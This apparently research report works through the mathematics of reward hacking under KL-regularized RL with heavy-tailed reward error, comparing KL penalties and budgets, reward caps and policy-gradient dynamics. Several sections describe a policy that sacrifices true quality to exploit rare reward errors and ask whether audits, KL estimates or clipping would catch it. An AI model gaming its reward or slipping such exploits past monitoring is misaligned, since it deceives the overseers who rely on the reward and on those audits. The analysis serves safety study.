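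R is either infinite at every positive KL budget or finite at all of them. Suppose a budget of 1 nat allowed arbitrarily high expected reward. We could then use one of the high-reward policies within that budget for a random one in a thousand outputs, and the base policy for the rest. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence is at most 0.001 nats. The mixture keeps a thousandth of the proxy gain, so a budget of 0.001 nats also allows arbitrarily high expected reward.

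For light tails, R(ε) is finite and has no jump at ε = 0. If U is exponential with mean 1, the earlier formula says that gaining g requires a divergence of g − ln(1 + g), so R(0.01) = 1.148 and R(0.0001) = 1.014. In this case, R(ε) is close to 1 + √(2ε) when ε is near zero.

### Two orders for the threshold policy

The threshold policy has two settings, the threshold t and the raised mass p. In the proof of Theorem 1, p = c/t, and t goes to infinity while c stays fixed. For a Pareto reward with minimum 1, the KL divergence vanishes in this limit while the proxy gain stays finite. c grows only after this limit is taken.

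Suppose we reverse the order, holding t fixed and raising c. We can't raise it past t, because p would exceed 1. When p reaches 1, the policy produces nothing but outputs above the threshold, and its KL divergence is

ln(1/q) = α ln t.

With α = 3 and t = 1,000, the KL divergence is 20.7 nats and the proxy gain is 1,498.5. Both go to infinity as t grows.

This second order of limits corresponds to the selection model from the original 2023 posts. Because the KL divergence grows, the bound on true gain eventually allows any gain, so the results for selection need further assumptions such as independence.

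### Changing both settings together

The earlier choice p = t^(−0.8) changes t and p together, giving unbounded proxy gain and vanishing KL along one sequence of policies. For a Pareto reward, we can work out exactly which choices of p give both results.

The proxy gain is at most tα/(α − 1), so t must go to infinity. The gain is then close to ptα/(α − 1), and it is unbounded exactly when pt goes to infinity. This makes p larger than 1/t, so the log ratio ln(p/q) lies between (α − 1) ln t and α ln t. The divergence is p times this log ratio, minus at most p, so it goes to zero exactly when p ln t does. The two conditions are therefore

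pt → ∞ and p ln t → 0.

Since the gain is proportional to pt, the second condition requires the gain to grow more slowly than t/ln t. The table shows results for five choices of p with α = 3, calculated here from the exact formulas.

| p | Proxy gain, t = 10⁶ | KL (nats), t = 10⁶ | Proxy gain, t = 10¹² | KL (nats), t = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 1.50 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.50 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1/√t | 1,500 | 0.034 | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
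| 1/(ln t)² | 7,860 | 0.18 | 2.0 × 10⁹ | 0.099 |
| 1/ln t | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 2.7 | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 41 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 83 |

Only the second and third rows satisfy both conditions. In the first row, the gain stays at 1.5. In the fourth, the gain is unbounded, but the divergence tends to α, which is 3 nats. The third row only narrowly satisfies the conditions, and squaring the threshold barely halves its divergence.

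### Capping the reward

Real rewards have a largest value, so suppose we cap U at B. If we hold B fixed and let the KL divergence go to zero, the proxy gain must go to zero too.

To see this, consider the total variation distance between two policies, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. Changing from one policy to the other moves that much probability, and at best it moves from the lowest reward to the highest. The change in expected reward is therefore at most the reward's range times the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(KL/2), which gives

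proxy gain ≤ (range of the reward) × √(KL/2).

This is the earlier sub-Gaussian bound with σ equal to half the range.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) applies the same inequality to the error instead of the reward. If every error lies in an interval of width M, the change in expected error is at most M√(KL/2). One of the preprint's examples shows that this bound can be fairly tight. Three outputs are equally likely and equally good, and the proxy overrates the second by 1. Raising the second output's probability from 1/3 to 0.4 and lowering the third's by the same amount gives a KL divergence of 0.0134 nats. The expected error rises by 0.067, compared with a bound of 0.082.

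When V is light-tailed, capping the error is enough to remove the jump, even if the reward itself is uncapped. Expected error and expected true utility can then rise only by amounts that vanish as KL goes to zero.

### Letting the cap grow at a fixed KL

Now hold the KL divergence at ε and let B grow. Consider a policy that makes outputs at the cap more likely. Under a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, the base policy reaches the cap with probability q = B^(−α). Raising this probability to p costs about

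p(α ln B + ln p − 1) nats.

When B is large, the first term in the brackets dominates the other two. Setting the cost equal to ε gives p ≈ ε/(α ln B), and since these outputs each earn B,

proxy gain ≈ εB/(α ln B).

This goes to infinity with B for any positive ε. No other policy does better to leading order, as we can check by setting λ slightly below (α ln B)/B in the Gibbs inequality.

The approximation is rough at realistic values of B because ln p is not small compared with α ln B. The table compares the approximation with the exact gain from raising the probability of reaching the cap, for α = 3 and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats.

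| Cap B | Base probability of reaching B | Raised probability | Proxy gain | εB/(α ln B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 10⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 39 | 29 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 309 | 241 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁵ |

If we take KL to zero first and then raise the cap, the proxy gain is zero at every cap. If we remove the cap first, the proxy gain is infinite at every positive KL and stays infinite as KL goes to zero. When the KL ε and the cap B change together, the gain is unbounded exactly when εB/ln B goes to infinity.

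At a fixed KL of ε, the true gain for a sub-Gaussian V is at most σ√(2ε), which doesn't depend on the cap B. At 0.01 nats, for example, the bound is 0.14σ however high the cap. Raising the cap therefore makes the true gain negligible relative to the proxy gain, but the bound forces the true gain to zero only if KL also goes to zero.

### How large a cap is large?

Suppose we want a proxy gain of 100 at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, again with α = 3. Outputs at the cap must then have probability p = 100/B. Substituting this into the cost gives

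B = 10,000 × (2 ln B + ln 100 − 1),

and the solution is about 287,000, or roughly 3 × 10⁵. (The leading approximation gives 386,000.) The policy reaches the cap about once in 2,900 outputs, and the base policy does so with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Choosing the best possible policy instead of this one lowers the required cap by less than 1%.

For a proxy gain of G, the same calculation gives

B ≈ (G/ε) × (ln(p/q) − 1).

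In the example, G/ε is 10,000 and the second factor is 28.7. A lighter power-law tail changes only the second factor. With α = 20, the required cap is 2.9 million, about ten times as high.

Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. This is correct as a statement about the limit, and because every real reward is bounded, the limiting result never literally describes a real system. For a given cap on the reward, a small enough KL divergence prevents a large proxy gain. With the cap at 287,000, cutting the divergence from 0.01 to 0.0001 nats reduces the gain from 100 to about 1.2, and cutting it to a millionth of a nat reduces the gain to about 0.014.

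A bound on the gain is useful only if it is low enough at the KL divergence that training allows. A cap of a million still permits a gain of 309 at 0.01 nats. The general inequality is much looser, allowing a gain of up to about 71,000 at the same cap and KL, because it has to hold for every base distribution. That includes one where the reward is equally likely to be 0 or the cap B, for which the inequality is nearly exact at small KL.

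The formula for B also clarifies when a bounded reward is "effectively" heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense. Its tail has to look like a power law up to values far above G/ε, where G is the smallest gain that would worry us and ε is the divergence we expect. For this purpose, a reward that follows a power law up to 50 and then stops is light-tailed.

The power law affects the result only through q, the base probability of reaching the cap. If a language model can reach the maximum reward only with one 500-token text, and assigns its tokens an average log probability of −2, then ln(1/q) is 1,000 rather than the 38 in the Pareto example. The cap needed for a gain of 100 at 0.01 nats rises to about 9.9 million. One output with a large enough reward is therefore sufficient, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, but the reward must be larger if the output is less probable.

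A developer could choose a low cap. Kwa and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on Atari games commonly does something similar by clipping each change in score to between −1 and 1, but they warn that this can backfire when extreme values are genuine. An agent that trades stocks should account for rare, enormous profits and losses, and a clipped reward gives it no reason to. The cap then removes some of the error in the reward but adds a new error, which grows with the share of true utility that lies in the tail.

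### The same jump in robust statistics

Kruse and colleagues found infinite-mean distributions close to a reference risk model. These are an example of the same jump, with the reference model in place of the base policy.

Blanchet and Murthy state in their introduction that every KL neighbourhood of a Pareto distribution contains a distribution whose tail is at least a constant times 1/(ln x)². Their proposition proves only the slightly weaker bound mentioned earlier, with 1/(ln x)³. The stronger claim is also true and easy to check, but the difference doesn't matter here because either tail has an infinite mean.

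Let the alternative exceed x with probability 1/(ln x)² for every x ≥ e. Its KL divergence from a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 works out here as

2α + ln 2 − ln α − 3/2,

which is 4.09 nats for α = 3. That is a large divergence, but we can dilute it as before. If we draw from the alternative with probability 0.0024 and from the Pareto distribution otherwise, the mixture is within 0.01 nats of the Pareto distribution. It still exceeds x with probability at least 0.0024/(ln x)², so it still has an infinite mean.

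As in the earlier mixture of two Pareto distributions, the divergence is finite because the average of ln x under the alternative is finite (here it is 2).

Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, ask a slightly different question. They fix a level x and look for the highest probability of exceeding x among all distributions within a KL divergence of δ. For a reference distribution with tail index α, their answer for large x is

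δ/(α ln x).

The worst distribution reweights the values above and below x just as the threshold policy does, so raising the probability of exceeding x from q to p requires a KL divergence of about p ln(p/q) nats. Since q is x^(−α) up to a slowly varying factor, ln(p/q) is close to α ln x, and a KL divergence of δ gives p ≈ δ/(α ln x).

The jump reappears when we multiply this probability by x. The product, xδ/(α ln x), goes to infinity as x grows for every positive δ, while under the reference distribution x times the probability of exceeding x goes to zero. Setting x = B and δ = ε in the product gives the gain at a cap B.

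As with the cap, the formula is only approximate at ordinary values of x. With α = 3 and δ = 0.01, it gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ at x = 1,000, where the exact worst case is 7.9 × 10⁻⁴. At x = 10¹² it gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the exact worst case is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. From x = 1,000 to x = 10¹², the reference probability falls by 27 orders of magnitude, while the worst case falls by a factor of about six.

The order of choices explains why this worst-case tail, 1/ln x, is heavier than Blanchet and Murthy's 1/(ln x)². We get the 1/ln x tail by choosing x and then finding the worst distribution for that x, so the distribution can change with x. Blanchet and Murthy's tail comes from a single distribution that has to have a heavy tail at every x. No single distribution in the neighbourhood can have a tail as heavy as a constant times 1/ln x throughout, because its average ln x would be infinite and so would its divergence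 from the Pareto distribution. At x = 10⁶, the mixture above guarantees a tail probability of only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with a worst case of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴.

### Whether another measure of distance removes the jump

How much a divergence increases when q is raised to p also shows whether it would have the same problem. Making KL symmetric by adding the divergence in the opposite direction gives the Jeffreys divergence, for which Birghila and colleagues find the same worst-case tail, δ/(α ln x). The opposite direction adds only about p nats, which is negligible next to pα ln x.

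The Jensen-Shannon divergence, another symmetric measure, is worse because it increases by at most a bounded amount per unit of probability moved, however rare the outputs were originally. For a fixed radius, the worst-case probability of exceeding x therefore approaches a positive constant as x grows.

Divergences that grow like a power of the probability ratio do better than KL, in line with the earlier results for Rényi divergence. Birghila and colleagues fitted a tail index of 2.03 to the largest claims among 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims. With the Hellinger divergence of order 2.86 and the radius of 0.01 that they used, the worst-case tail index is about 1.32, so the worst-case mean is still finite. Their worst-case estimates were only slightly more cautious than ordinary 95% confidence intervals. With KL, the worst-case expected claim would have been infinite at any positive radius.

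The infinite means also make measures of extreme risk uninformative. For regularly varying tails with an index above 1, and for tails such as e^(−√x), Deo shows that the worst-case average of the most extreme losses is infinite in every KL neighbourhood, whether the average covers the worst 5% or the worst 0.001%. Deo avoids this with a divergence that grows faster than any power of the probability ratio, which excludes distributions whose power-law tails have a smaller index than the reference. For a reference index above 1, the worst-case average is then finite. As the losses become more extreme, it grows at the same rate as the reference average on a logarithmic scale.

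## Does the best policy under a fixed KL penalty or a fixed KL budget behave this way?

When proxy reward is heavy-tailed, there is no best policy under a KL penalty. By Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues, for any M, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a divergence below 1 nat. Its penalized objective, Eπ[U] − β KL, is above M − β, so the objective has no upper limit, however large β is. There is therefore no "optimal policy as β goes to zero". A KL budget has the same problem, because expected proxy reward has no upper limit at any positive budget.

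The usual formula for the optimal policy fails for the same reason. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that the optimum is an exponential tilt of the base policy, provided that e^(U/β) has a finite average under the base policy. A heavy upper tail makes that average infinite for every β. Similarly, according to *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (2024), a nonnegative heavy-tailed variable can be tilted only towards smaller values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that KL regularization fails because exponential tilting puts too much probability on extreme rewards. That explanation requires a cap on the reward, since otherwise the tilted policy doesn't exist.

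(If we allow policies with infinite expected reward and finite KL, such as the mixture of two Pareto distributions above, they do reach the supremum. But there are infinitely many of them, and the objective ranks them all equally.)

### Many ways to score highly

A high penalized score doesn't require a small KL divergence. Let β = 1 and let U be Pareto with α = 3 and minimum 1. A policy that produces only outputs above 1,000 improves on the base policy's penalized score by about 1,478, with a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. The policy with p = t^(−0.8) achieves the same improvement with a divergence of only 8 × 10⁻¹¹ nats, but its threshold t has to be about 9 × 10¹⁴.

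A policy can also have both a high score and a large true gain. To build one, we can follow any policy with a finite divergence 99.9% of the time, and a policy with an enormous proxy reward and a tiny divergence the other 0.1%. The combined score can be as high as we like, and 99.9% of the first policy's true gain remains. If V is normal with standard deviation σ, for example, the first policy could raise the mean of V by 3σ with a divergence of 4.5 nats.

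Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their low-KL policies as "not a unique optimal policy, just one family of high-performing policies". They write that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that reward and KL are more likely to both go to infinity, which might let true utility grow as well.

### Restoring an optimum with a cap

To get a definite optimum, we can cap the error at B and then let B grow. Some risk analysts similarly truncate a heavy-tailed reference model, although Kruse and colleagues object that the truncation level "always remains somewhat arbitrary". The same objection applies to B, so the results below matter mainly for how they change with B.

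Let V be normal with mean 0 and variance σ². Let X be independent of V and Pareto with minimum 1, except that any value above B becomes B. The base policy then reaches the cap with probability B^(−α).

The optimal policy is an exponential tilt of some strength λ. Since

e^(λU) = e^(λV) × e^(λX),

and V and X are independent, this amounts to tilting each of them separately. They remain independent, and the total KL divergence is the sum of the two separate divergences.

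Tilting a normal variable moves its mean by λσ² and leaves its variance unchanged, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also finds for a normal reference model. The KL divergence from the original distribution is λ²σ²/2 nats. The true gain is therefore λσ², and the distribution of the error affects it only if it changes λ.

### With the penalty fixed

Under a KL penalty, λ = 1/β, so

true gain = σ²/β

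for every cap B. It doesn't vanish as B grows.

The KL divergence doesn't vanish either. Once B is large, tilting puts nearly all the probability of X at the cap. With β = 1, α = 3 and B = 10,000, the policy reaches the cap in 99.97% of its outputs. Making an event of probability B^(−α) nearly certain costs about α ln B nats, so

KL ≈ α ln B + σ²/(2β²).

This optimal policy almost always produces outputs with extreme reward error, unlike the low-KL threshold policies. If the error and true utility are independent, these outputs also have somewhat higher true utility than usual.

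Separate tilting also explains Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, which covers independent, light-tailed V and X. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy tilts V more strongly, so the mean of V goes to infinity if V has no upper limit. Any capped error is light-tailed, so the theorem applies here at every B, in agreement with σ²/β.

However, the theorem needs a stronger assumption than light tails, because its proof assumes that an optimum exists at every small β. If X is exponential with mean 1, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite for β ≤ 1, so the objective again has no maximum. The proof works if the tails of V and X are lighter than every exponential.

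### With the budget fixed

Under a KL budget of d nats, the optimal policy is still an exponential tilt. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that this policy is unique and that its strength λ is the value at which the divergence equals d. As B grows, λ must fall to keep the divergence from exceeding d.

We can estimate λ from the probability of reaching the cap. Tilting multiplies this probability by about e^(λB), which gives p ≈ B^(−α) e^(λB), and therefore

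λ ≈ (α ln B + ln p)/B.

From the earlier calculation for a capped reward, p is roughly d/(α ln B), so ln p changes slowly. To leading order, λ is α ln B/B and the true gain is

σ² α ln B/B,

which goes to zero as B grows. The proxy gain is still about dB/(α ln B), so the product of the two gains is close to σ²d, and the true gain is roughly inversely proportional to the proxy gain.

The table compares a penalty of β = 1 with a budget of 1 nat, for α = 3 and σ = 1. The values were calculated for this report by solving for the exact tilt.

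| Cap B | KL (nats), β = 1 | Proxy gain, β = 1 | True gain, β = 1 | β that gives 1 nat | Proxy gain, 1 nat | True gain, 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 28.1 | 10⁴ | 1 | 410 | 428 | 0.0024 |
| 10⁶ | 41.9 | 10⁶ | 1 | 26,500 | 27,200 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁸ | 55.8 | 10⁸ | 1 | 1.95 million | 1.99 million | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The leading-order formula slightly overestimates the true gain, giving 0.0028 at B = 10⁴ and 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ at B = 10⁶.

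The true gain vanishes here for a different reason. The KL divergence stays at 1 nat, which by the general bound would allow a true gain of up to 1.41σ. But at B = 10⁴, only about three millionths of a nat of the optimal policy's divergence comes from changing the distribution of V, and the rest from changing the distribution of X.

A larger budget barely raises the true gain until it is large enough for the policy to reach the cap almost every time. At B = 10⁴, raising the budget from 1 nat to 10 multiplies the proxy gain by nine but raises the true gain only from 0.0024 to 0.0027. Reaching the cap every time takes 27.6 nats, and any budget beyond that goes toward raising V, so a budget of 30 nats gives a true gain of about 2.2. At B = 10⁶, reaching the cap every time takes 41.4 nats, so the true gain at 30 nats is about 0.00004.

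### Why the two forms part company

The penalty β that gives the same optimal policy as a fixed KL budget depends on the reward, although people often treat the two forms as interchangeable. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, describes the penalized form as the Lagrangian form of the KL-constrained problem for a suitable multiplier, which is correct for a given reward. For a budget of 1 nat, the matching β is 410 at B = 10⁴ and 26,500 at B = 10⁶.

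With a penalty of β per nat of KL, the policy can raise proxy reward by increasing either the true value V or the error X. The first small increase in V takes little KL, but each further increase takes more. The optimal policy increases V until another nat used this way would raise proxy reward by only β, which happens at a true gain of σ²/β. If β is fixed, the amount of KL used to increase X doesn't change this gain.

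With a fixed budget, increasing V and increasing X draw on the same nats. Raising the cap means each nat used on errors adds more reward, so the implied KL penalty rises and the best policy gains less V. In related work on the economics of robust decisions, *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that preferences with an entropy penalty and preferences with an entropy constraint are observationally equivalent but rank alternatives differently.

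The dependence on the cap is also specific to KL. Zhang and colleagues derive the optimal policy under a budget for Rényi divergence of order r. This policy exists if U has a finite moment of order r/(r − 1). For order 2, it weights each output in proportion to how far U exceeds some level, and gives no weight to outputs below it. With α = 3, σ = 1 and no cap on the error, a budget of 0.1 nats gives a proxy gain of about 0.43, of which about 0.25 is true gain. The true share, about 57%, is the variance of V divided by the variance of U.

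### Which form do developers use?

Researchers use both fixed KL penalties and fixed KL budgets, sometimes in the same project. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization models with fixed penalties of β = 0.1 and 0.03. For models that continued a text in a given style, they adjusted β during training to reach a KL divergence of 6 or 10 nats. They did this because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences.

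Their controller changes β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the KL divergence is above the target and lowering it when the divergence is below. If training found the optimal policy, this would be equivalent to a fixed KL budget, because β would settle at the value where the divergence equals the target. From a starting value of 1, β would take at least 304 updates to reach the 410 in the table.

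In the capped example, a fixed β gives very little control over the optimal policy's divergence. With B = 10⁴, halving β from 820 to 410 raises the divergence from about 0.000004 nats to 1 nat, and halving β again raises it to 27.5 nats. Over this range, the optimal policy goes from almost never reaching the cap to reaching it most of the time.

Sampling from the base policy wouldn't reveal this. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of the optimal policy by drawing many outputs from the base policy and reweighting them by e^(U/β). In the capped example, the base policy reaches the cap once in 10¹² outputs, so even a million samples would almost certainly miss it. At β = 410, a researcher using this estimate would conclude that the optimal policy hardly differs from the base policy.

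### The authors' arguments that failure is likely

Kwa and colleagues concede that their low-KL policies are not the only high-scoring ones, but they argue that catastrophic Goodhart is likely in several settings.

One is an objective that applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to expected proxy reward. The paper prints this objective with a plus sign before the KL term, which would reward divergence, but the argument needs a minus sign:

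s(Eπ[U]) − KL(π‖π0),

where s is always below 1 but approaches 1 as expected reward grows. By Theorem 1, policies can bring this objective as close to 1 as we like. Since s is below 1, any policy that scores at least 1 − ε must have a KL divergence below ε. If V is sub-Gaussian, the general bound then limits the true gain to σ√(2ε).

This argument is sound, and it doesn't require V and X to be independent. It works because extra proxy reward eventually adds almost nothing to the objective, while divergence is still penalized. But the function must apply to the average reward over all outputs. RLHF normally scores each text separately, and applying a sigmoid to each score would bound the reward. Extreme errors would then contribute little, and the construction would fail.

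Another argument applies when there is a cap or target on KL. Kwa and colleagues imagine an AI that can adjust the true quality of its responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how severe each hack is. They argue that it will offset the added KL from more severe hacks by reducing quality, because hacking less often would lower the proxy reward much more.

We can check this by giving each adjustment a cost. Let v be the gain in quality, f the frequency of hacking and S the error on each hack. If quality and hacking are independent, then

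proxy gain ≈ v + fS,

KL ≈ v²/(2σ²) + f(ln f + α ln S − 1).

With σ = 1, α = 3, S = 10,000 and a budget of 1 nat, using half the budget on quality gives v = 1, and the other half allows hacking 2.2% of the time, for a total proxy gain of about 220. Using the whole budget on hacking raises its frequency to 4.3% and the proxy gain to about 426. When v = 1, taking a small amount of KL away from quality lowers the proxy reward by 1 unit per nat, compared with about 420 for hacking.

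The argument therefore holds for a KL budget. Quality falls until an extra nat raises the reward by the same amount whether it is used for quality or for hacks, which happens at v ≈ 0.0024, as in the table. With a fixed penalty, quality would settle at σ²/β however severe the hacks became.

They also argue that maximizing the penalized objective always produces a very large proxy reward, and that extreme optimization of an imperfect proxy can reduce true utility when V and X trade off against each other. Such a tradeoff requires V and X to be dependent, and it can reverse the comparison between the penalty and the budget. Suppose outputs at the cap have an average V of −2 under the base policy, while other outputs average 0, with the same variance as before. With B = 10⁴ and β = 1, the optimal policy under the penalty nearly always produces outputs at the cap, and true utility falls by about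 1. Under a budget of 1 nat, the optimal policy produces them only about 4% of the time, and true utility falls by about 0.07.

### Policies that are nearly optimal

Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so it also matters how much V can vary among near-optimal policies. Yang and colleagues show that if a policy stays within the KL budget and its expected reward is ε below the best possible, its divergence from the optimal policy is at most λε.

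In the example with B = 10⁴ and a budget of 1 nat, a policy that achieves 99% of the best proxy gain can differ from the optimum by about 0.01 nats. This allows a true gain of up to about 0.15σ, about 60 times the optimal policy's. A policy can come close to this limit by using 1% of its KL budget to increase V. As B grows, the optimal policy's true gain vanishes, but the limit for policies within 1% of the best proxy gain hardly changes, because λ falls about as fast as the proxy gain rises.

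A fixed penalty constrains V even less. The proof of the Gibbs formula implies that a policy's shortfall in the penalized objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. With β = 1 and B = 10⁴, the optimal policy improves the objective by about 9,970, so a policy that misses 1% of that improvement is about 100 nats from the optimal policy. Its mean true utility can be as much as 14σ above or below the optimal policy's.

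## Would training find such a policy, and what have experiments shown?

Ordinary training would probably not find the low-KL policies constructed above if their high-scoring outputs are extremely rare and unlike any more common outputs. Experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards have shown that training can exploit a heavy-tailed error when it can approach that error in small steps. But the KL divergence in those experiments either grew or was not reported, so none of them demonstrates a huge proxy reward at a vanishing divergence.

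### How many samples the search takes

A training process that learns from sampled outputs can reinforce an output only after sampling it. If U is Pareto with minimum 1, the base policy produces an output with U above t about once in t^α samples. The table uses the thresholds from the earlier comparison of tail indices, in which a policy gained 10 in expected proxy reward at 0.01 nats. The last column gives the typical largest reward among 40,000 samples, roughly the number in one of the training runs described below.

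| α | Threshold t | Base samples needed to meet one output above t | Typical largest reward in 40,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,280 | 46,000 | 1,170 |
| 2 | 4,510 | 2.0 × 10⁷ | 200 |
| 3 | 13,300 | 2.3 × 10¹² | 34 |
| 5 | 34,300 | 4.8 × 10²² | 8.3 |
| 20 | 224,000 | 10¹⁰⁷ | 1.7 |

A small run has a fair chance of sampling the outputs it needs when α = 1.5, but practically none when α = 3.

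In training, drawing n samples effectively caps the reward near n^(1/α). Doubling the number of samples raises this cap by 59% when α = 1.5, by 26% when α = 3 and by 3.5% when α = 20. With α = 3 and 40,000 samples, the largest reward is about 34. Raising the probability of reaching it from 1 in 40,000 to 0.0027 uses 0.01 nats and increases expected proxy reward by about 0.09, whereas a gain of 10 is theoretically possible at the same divergence.

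The tail index therefore matters much more for search than for the existence of the policies.

This estimate assumes that training has to find extreme outputs by sampling from the base policy. But training changes the policy, so outputs that were once too rare to sample can become common. Whether this happens depends on how outputs resemble each other, which can't be determined from the distribution of rewards. If a slightly odd text scores slightly too high and a very odd text scores much too high, training can move from one to the other, but there may be no such intermediate steps if the only overrated text is a particular string of gibberish.

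### Would anyone notice?

When Kwa and his co-authors first presented the KL result online, they warned that these policies could be impossible to distinguish from the base policy by their behavior. A reader objected that training would probably have to sample some of the extreme outputs to learn such a policy, so developers could see them. Rewards large enough to change the policy despite their rarity should also be easy to catch as outliers.

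Kwa called this a fair criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". He said his main concern was future forms of reinforcement learning, which might optimize well enough that a model pursues high reward in situations it never met during training, or might be too opaque for people to see the outliers. He gave the example of an agent that simulates situations internally, but said he had no particular sense that the field was heading that way.

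The objection is convincing for current methods. The policy in the α = 3 row of the table exceeds its threshold in about one of every 2,000 outputs, and their rewards average about 20,000. A log of 10,000 outputs from this policy would contain about five such rewards among ordinary ones of one or two. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) illustrates how visible such values are. Its 10,000 draws from a normal distribution spanned less than 10, while 10,000 draws from a Lomax distribution (a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero) included values around 400. For a tail index of 1.5, the n^(1/α) rule gives about 460.

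A small audit is less reliable, because someone who reads 1,000 outputs from the same policy has a 61% chance of seeing none of the extreme ones.

The usual estimate of KL divergence has the same weakness. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) describes the common practice of averaging the log ratio of new to old probability over sampled outputs. For the policy above, about 94% of batches of 128 outputs contain no extreme output and give an estimate of −0.0005 nats. A batch with one extreme output gives about 0.16 nats. The average over many batches is the correct 0.01 nats, but no single batch gives an estimate close to that.

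Rare outputs with extreme log ratios make these estimates noisy, so developers often clip each log ratio to between −τ and τ. Tang and colleagues analyse how to choose τ. A lower τ reduces the noise but introduces an error that more data can't remove. Their analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so a rare output can't contribute much to the average.

The earlier formulas imply that, with an unbounded reward, clipping the log ratio of a whole text would remove the protection that a light tail gives. If U is exponential with mean 1 and a policy raises the probability of exceeding t = 10,000 to p = 0.01, expected proxy reward rises by 100. The true KL divergence is 99.9 nats, but clipping at τ = 10 reduces it to 0.09, because each extreme output counts as 10 nats instead of about 10,000. If we raise t further and set p = 1/√t, the proxy gain grows like √t while the clipped divergence goes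 to zero. Clipping also allows unlimited proxy gain at vanishing divergence for any other unbounded reward, even a normally distributed one.

### What policy gradient does with rare outputs

Most RLHF uses policy gradient methods, which adjust the model's parameters in the direction that increases expected reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that reward errors on improbable outputs barely affect this process. They compare training on the true reward with training on a proxy that differs from it only on a set Z of outputs. If the base policy rarely produces outputs in Z, the two trained policies stay close in total variation distance for a given length of training.

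Part of the reason is that a model rarely samples improbable outputs. But their proof uses exact gradients, which include every output whether or not the model samples it. Improbable outputs still have little effect because, in a softmax policy (one that turns a score for each output, called a logit, into a probability), each output's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by its probability.

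The conditions are restrictive. Shang and colleagues assume a single prompt, rewards between −1 and 1, logits that are linear in the parameters, and infinitesimally small training steps with no KL penalty. To keep the two policies within a distance η up to time T, they require

π0(Z) ≤ 2η / (D e^(10b²T)),

where D is the largest reward error and b is the length of the longest feature vector, the list of numbers that describes an output. For η = 0.01, b = 1 and D = 2, the set Z may have a base probability of up to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ if T = 1, but only 1.9 × 10⁻²⁴ if T = 5. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as training continues.

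Their limit on rewards also excludes the case of interest here, where rarer outputs have larger errors. We can extend the idea with a simple model. Suppose there are only two outputs, each with its own logit, and the rarer one scores R more than the other. Under exact policy gradient without a KL penalty, its probability p grows at the rate

dp/dt = 2R p²(1 − p)²,

where t is temporarily training time. Starting from a small probability q, the rarer output takes a time of about 1/(2Rq) to reach a probability of one half. If an output with reward R has a base probability of R^(−α), as a Pareto tail suggests, the time is

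R^(α − 1)/2.

For α = 3, this is about 50 when R = 10, 5,000 when R = 100, and 9 × 10⁷ when R = 13,300. A larger reward strengthens the gradient, but its lower probability weakens the gradient more whenever α is above 1. Exact policy gradient therefore amplifies outputs with moderately high rewards long before it amplifies those with extreme rewards. With α = 1.1, the delay almost disappears, since an output with ten times the reward takes only 26% longer.

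They also show that if a mediocre output is more probable than the best one, policy gradient can move probability to the mediocre output and stall there for an arbitrarily long time. A model trained on a heavy-tailed reward may likewise settle on common outputs that score fairly well, without ever approaching the tail.

Two things could defeat this protection. The first is similarity between outputs. In Shang and colleagues' model, reinforcing one output also raises the logits of outputs with similar features, so training can make an output more probable without sampling it.

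The other is luck. A rare output contributes little to the expected gradient because it is almost never sampled, but if it is sampled, its reward can dominate the update. Suppose every output has its own logit and none is common. In the simplest policy gradient method, with a step size of 0.001 and one sample per update, sampling an output with a reward of 20,000 raises its logit by 20 and multiplies its probability by nearly 500 million. This single step would raise a base probability of 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ to about 0.0002, which is close to the kind of policy the theorem describes.

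### Best-of-N selection

Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of heavy-tailed error with synthetic numbers rather than a language model. In each trial they drew N independent pairs of V and X, kept the pair with the highest U = V + X, and recorded its V. They varied N from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials.

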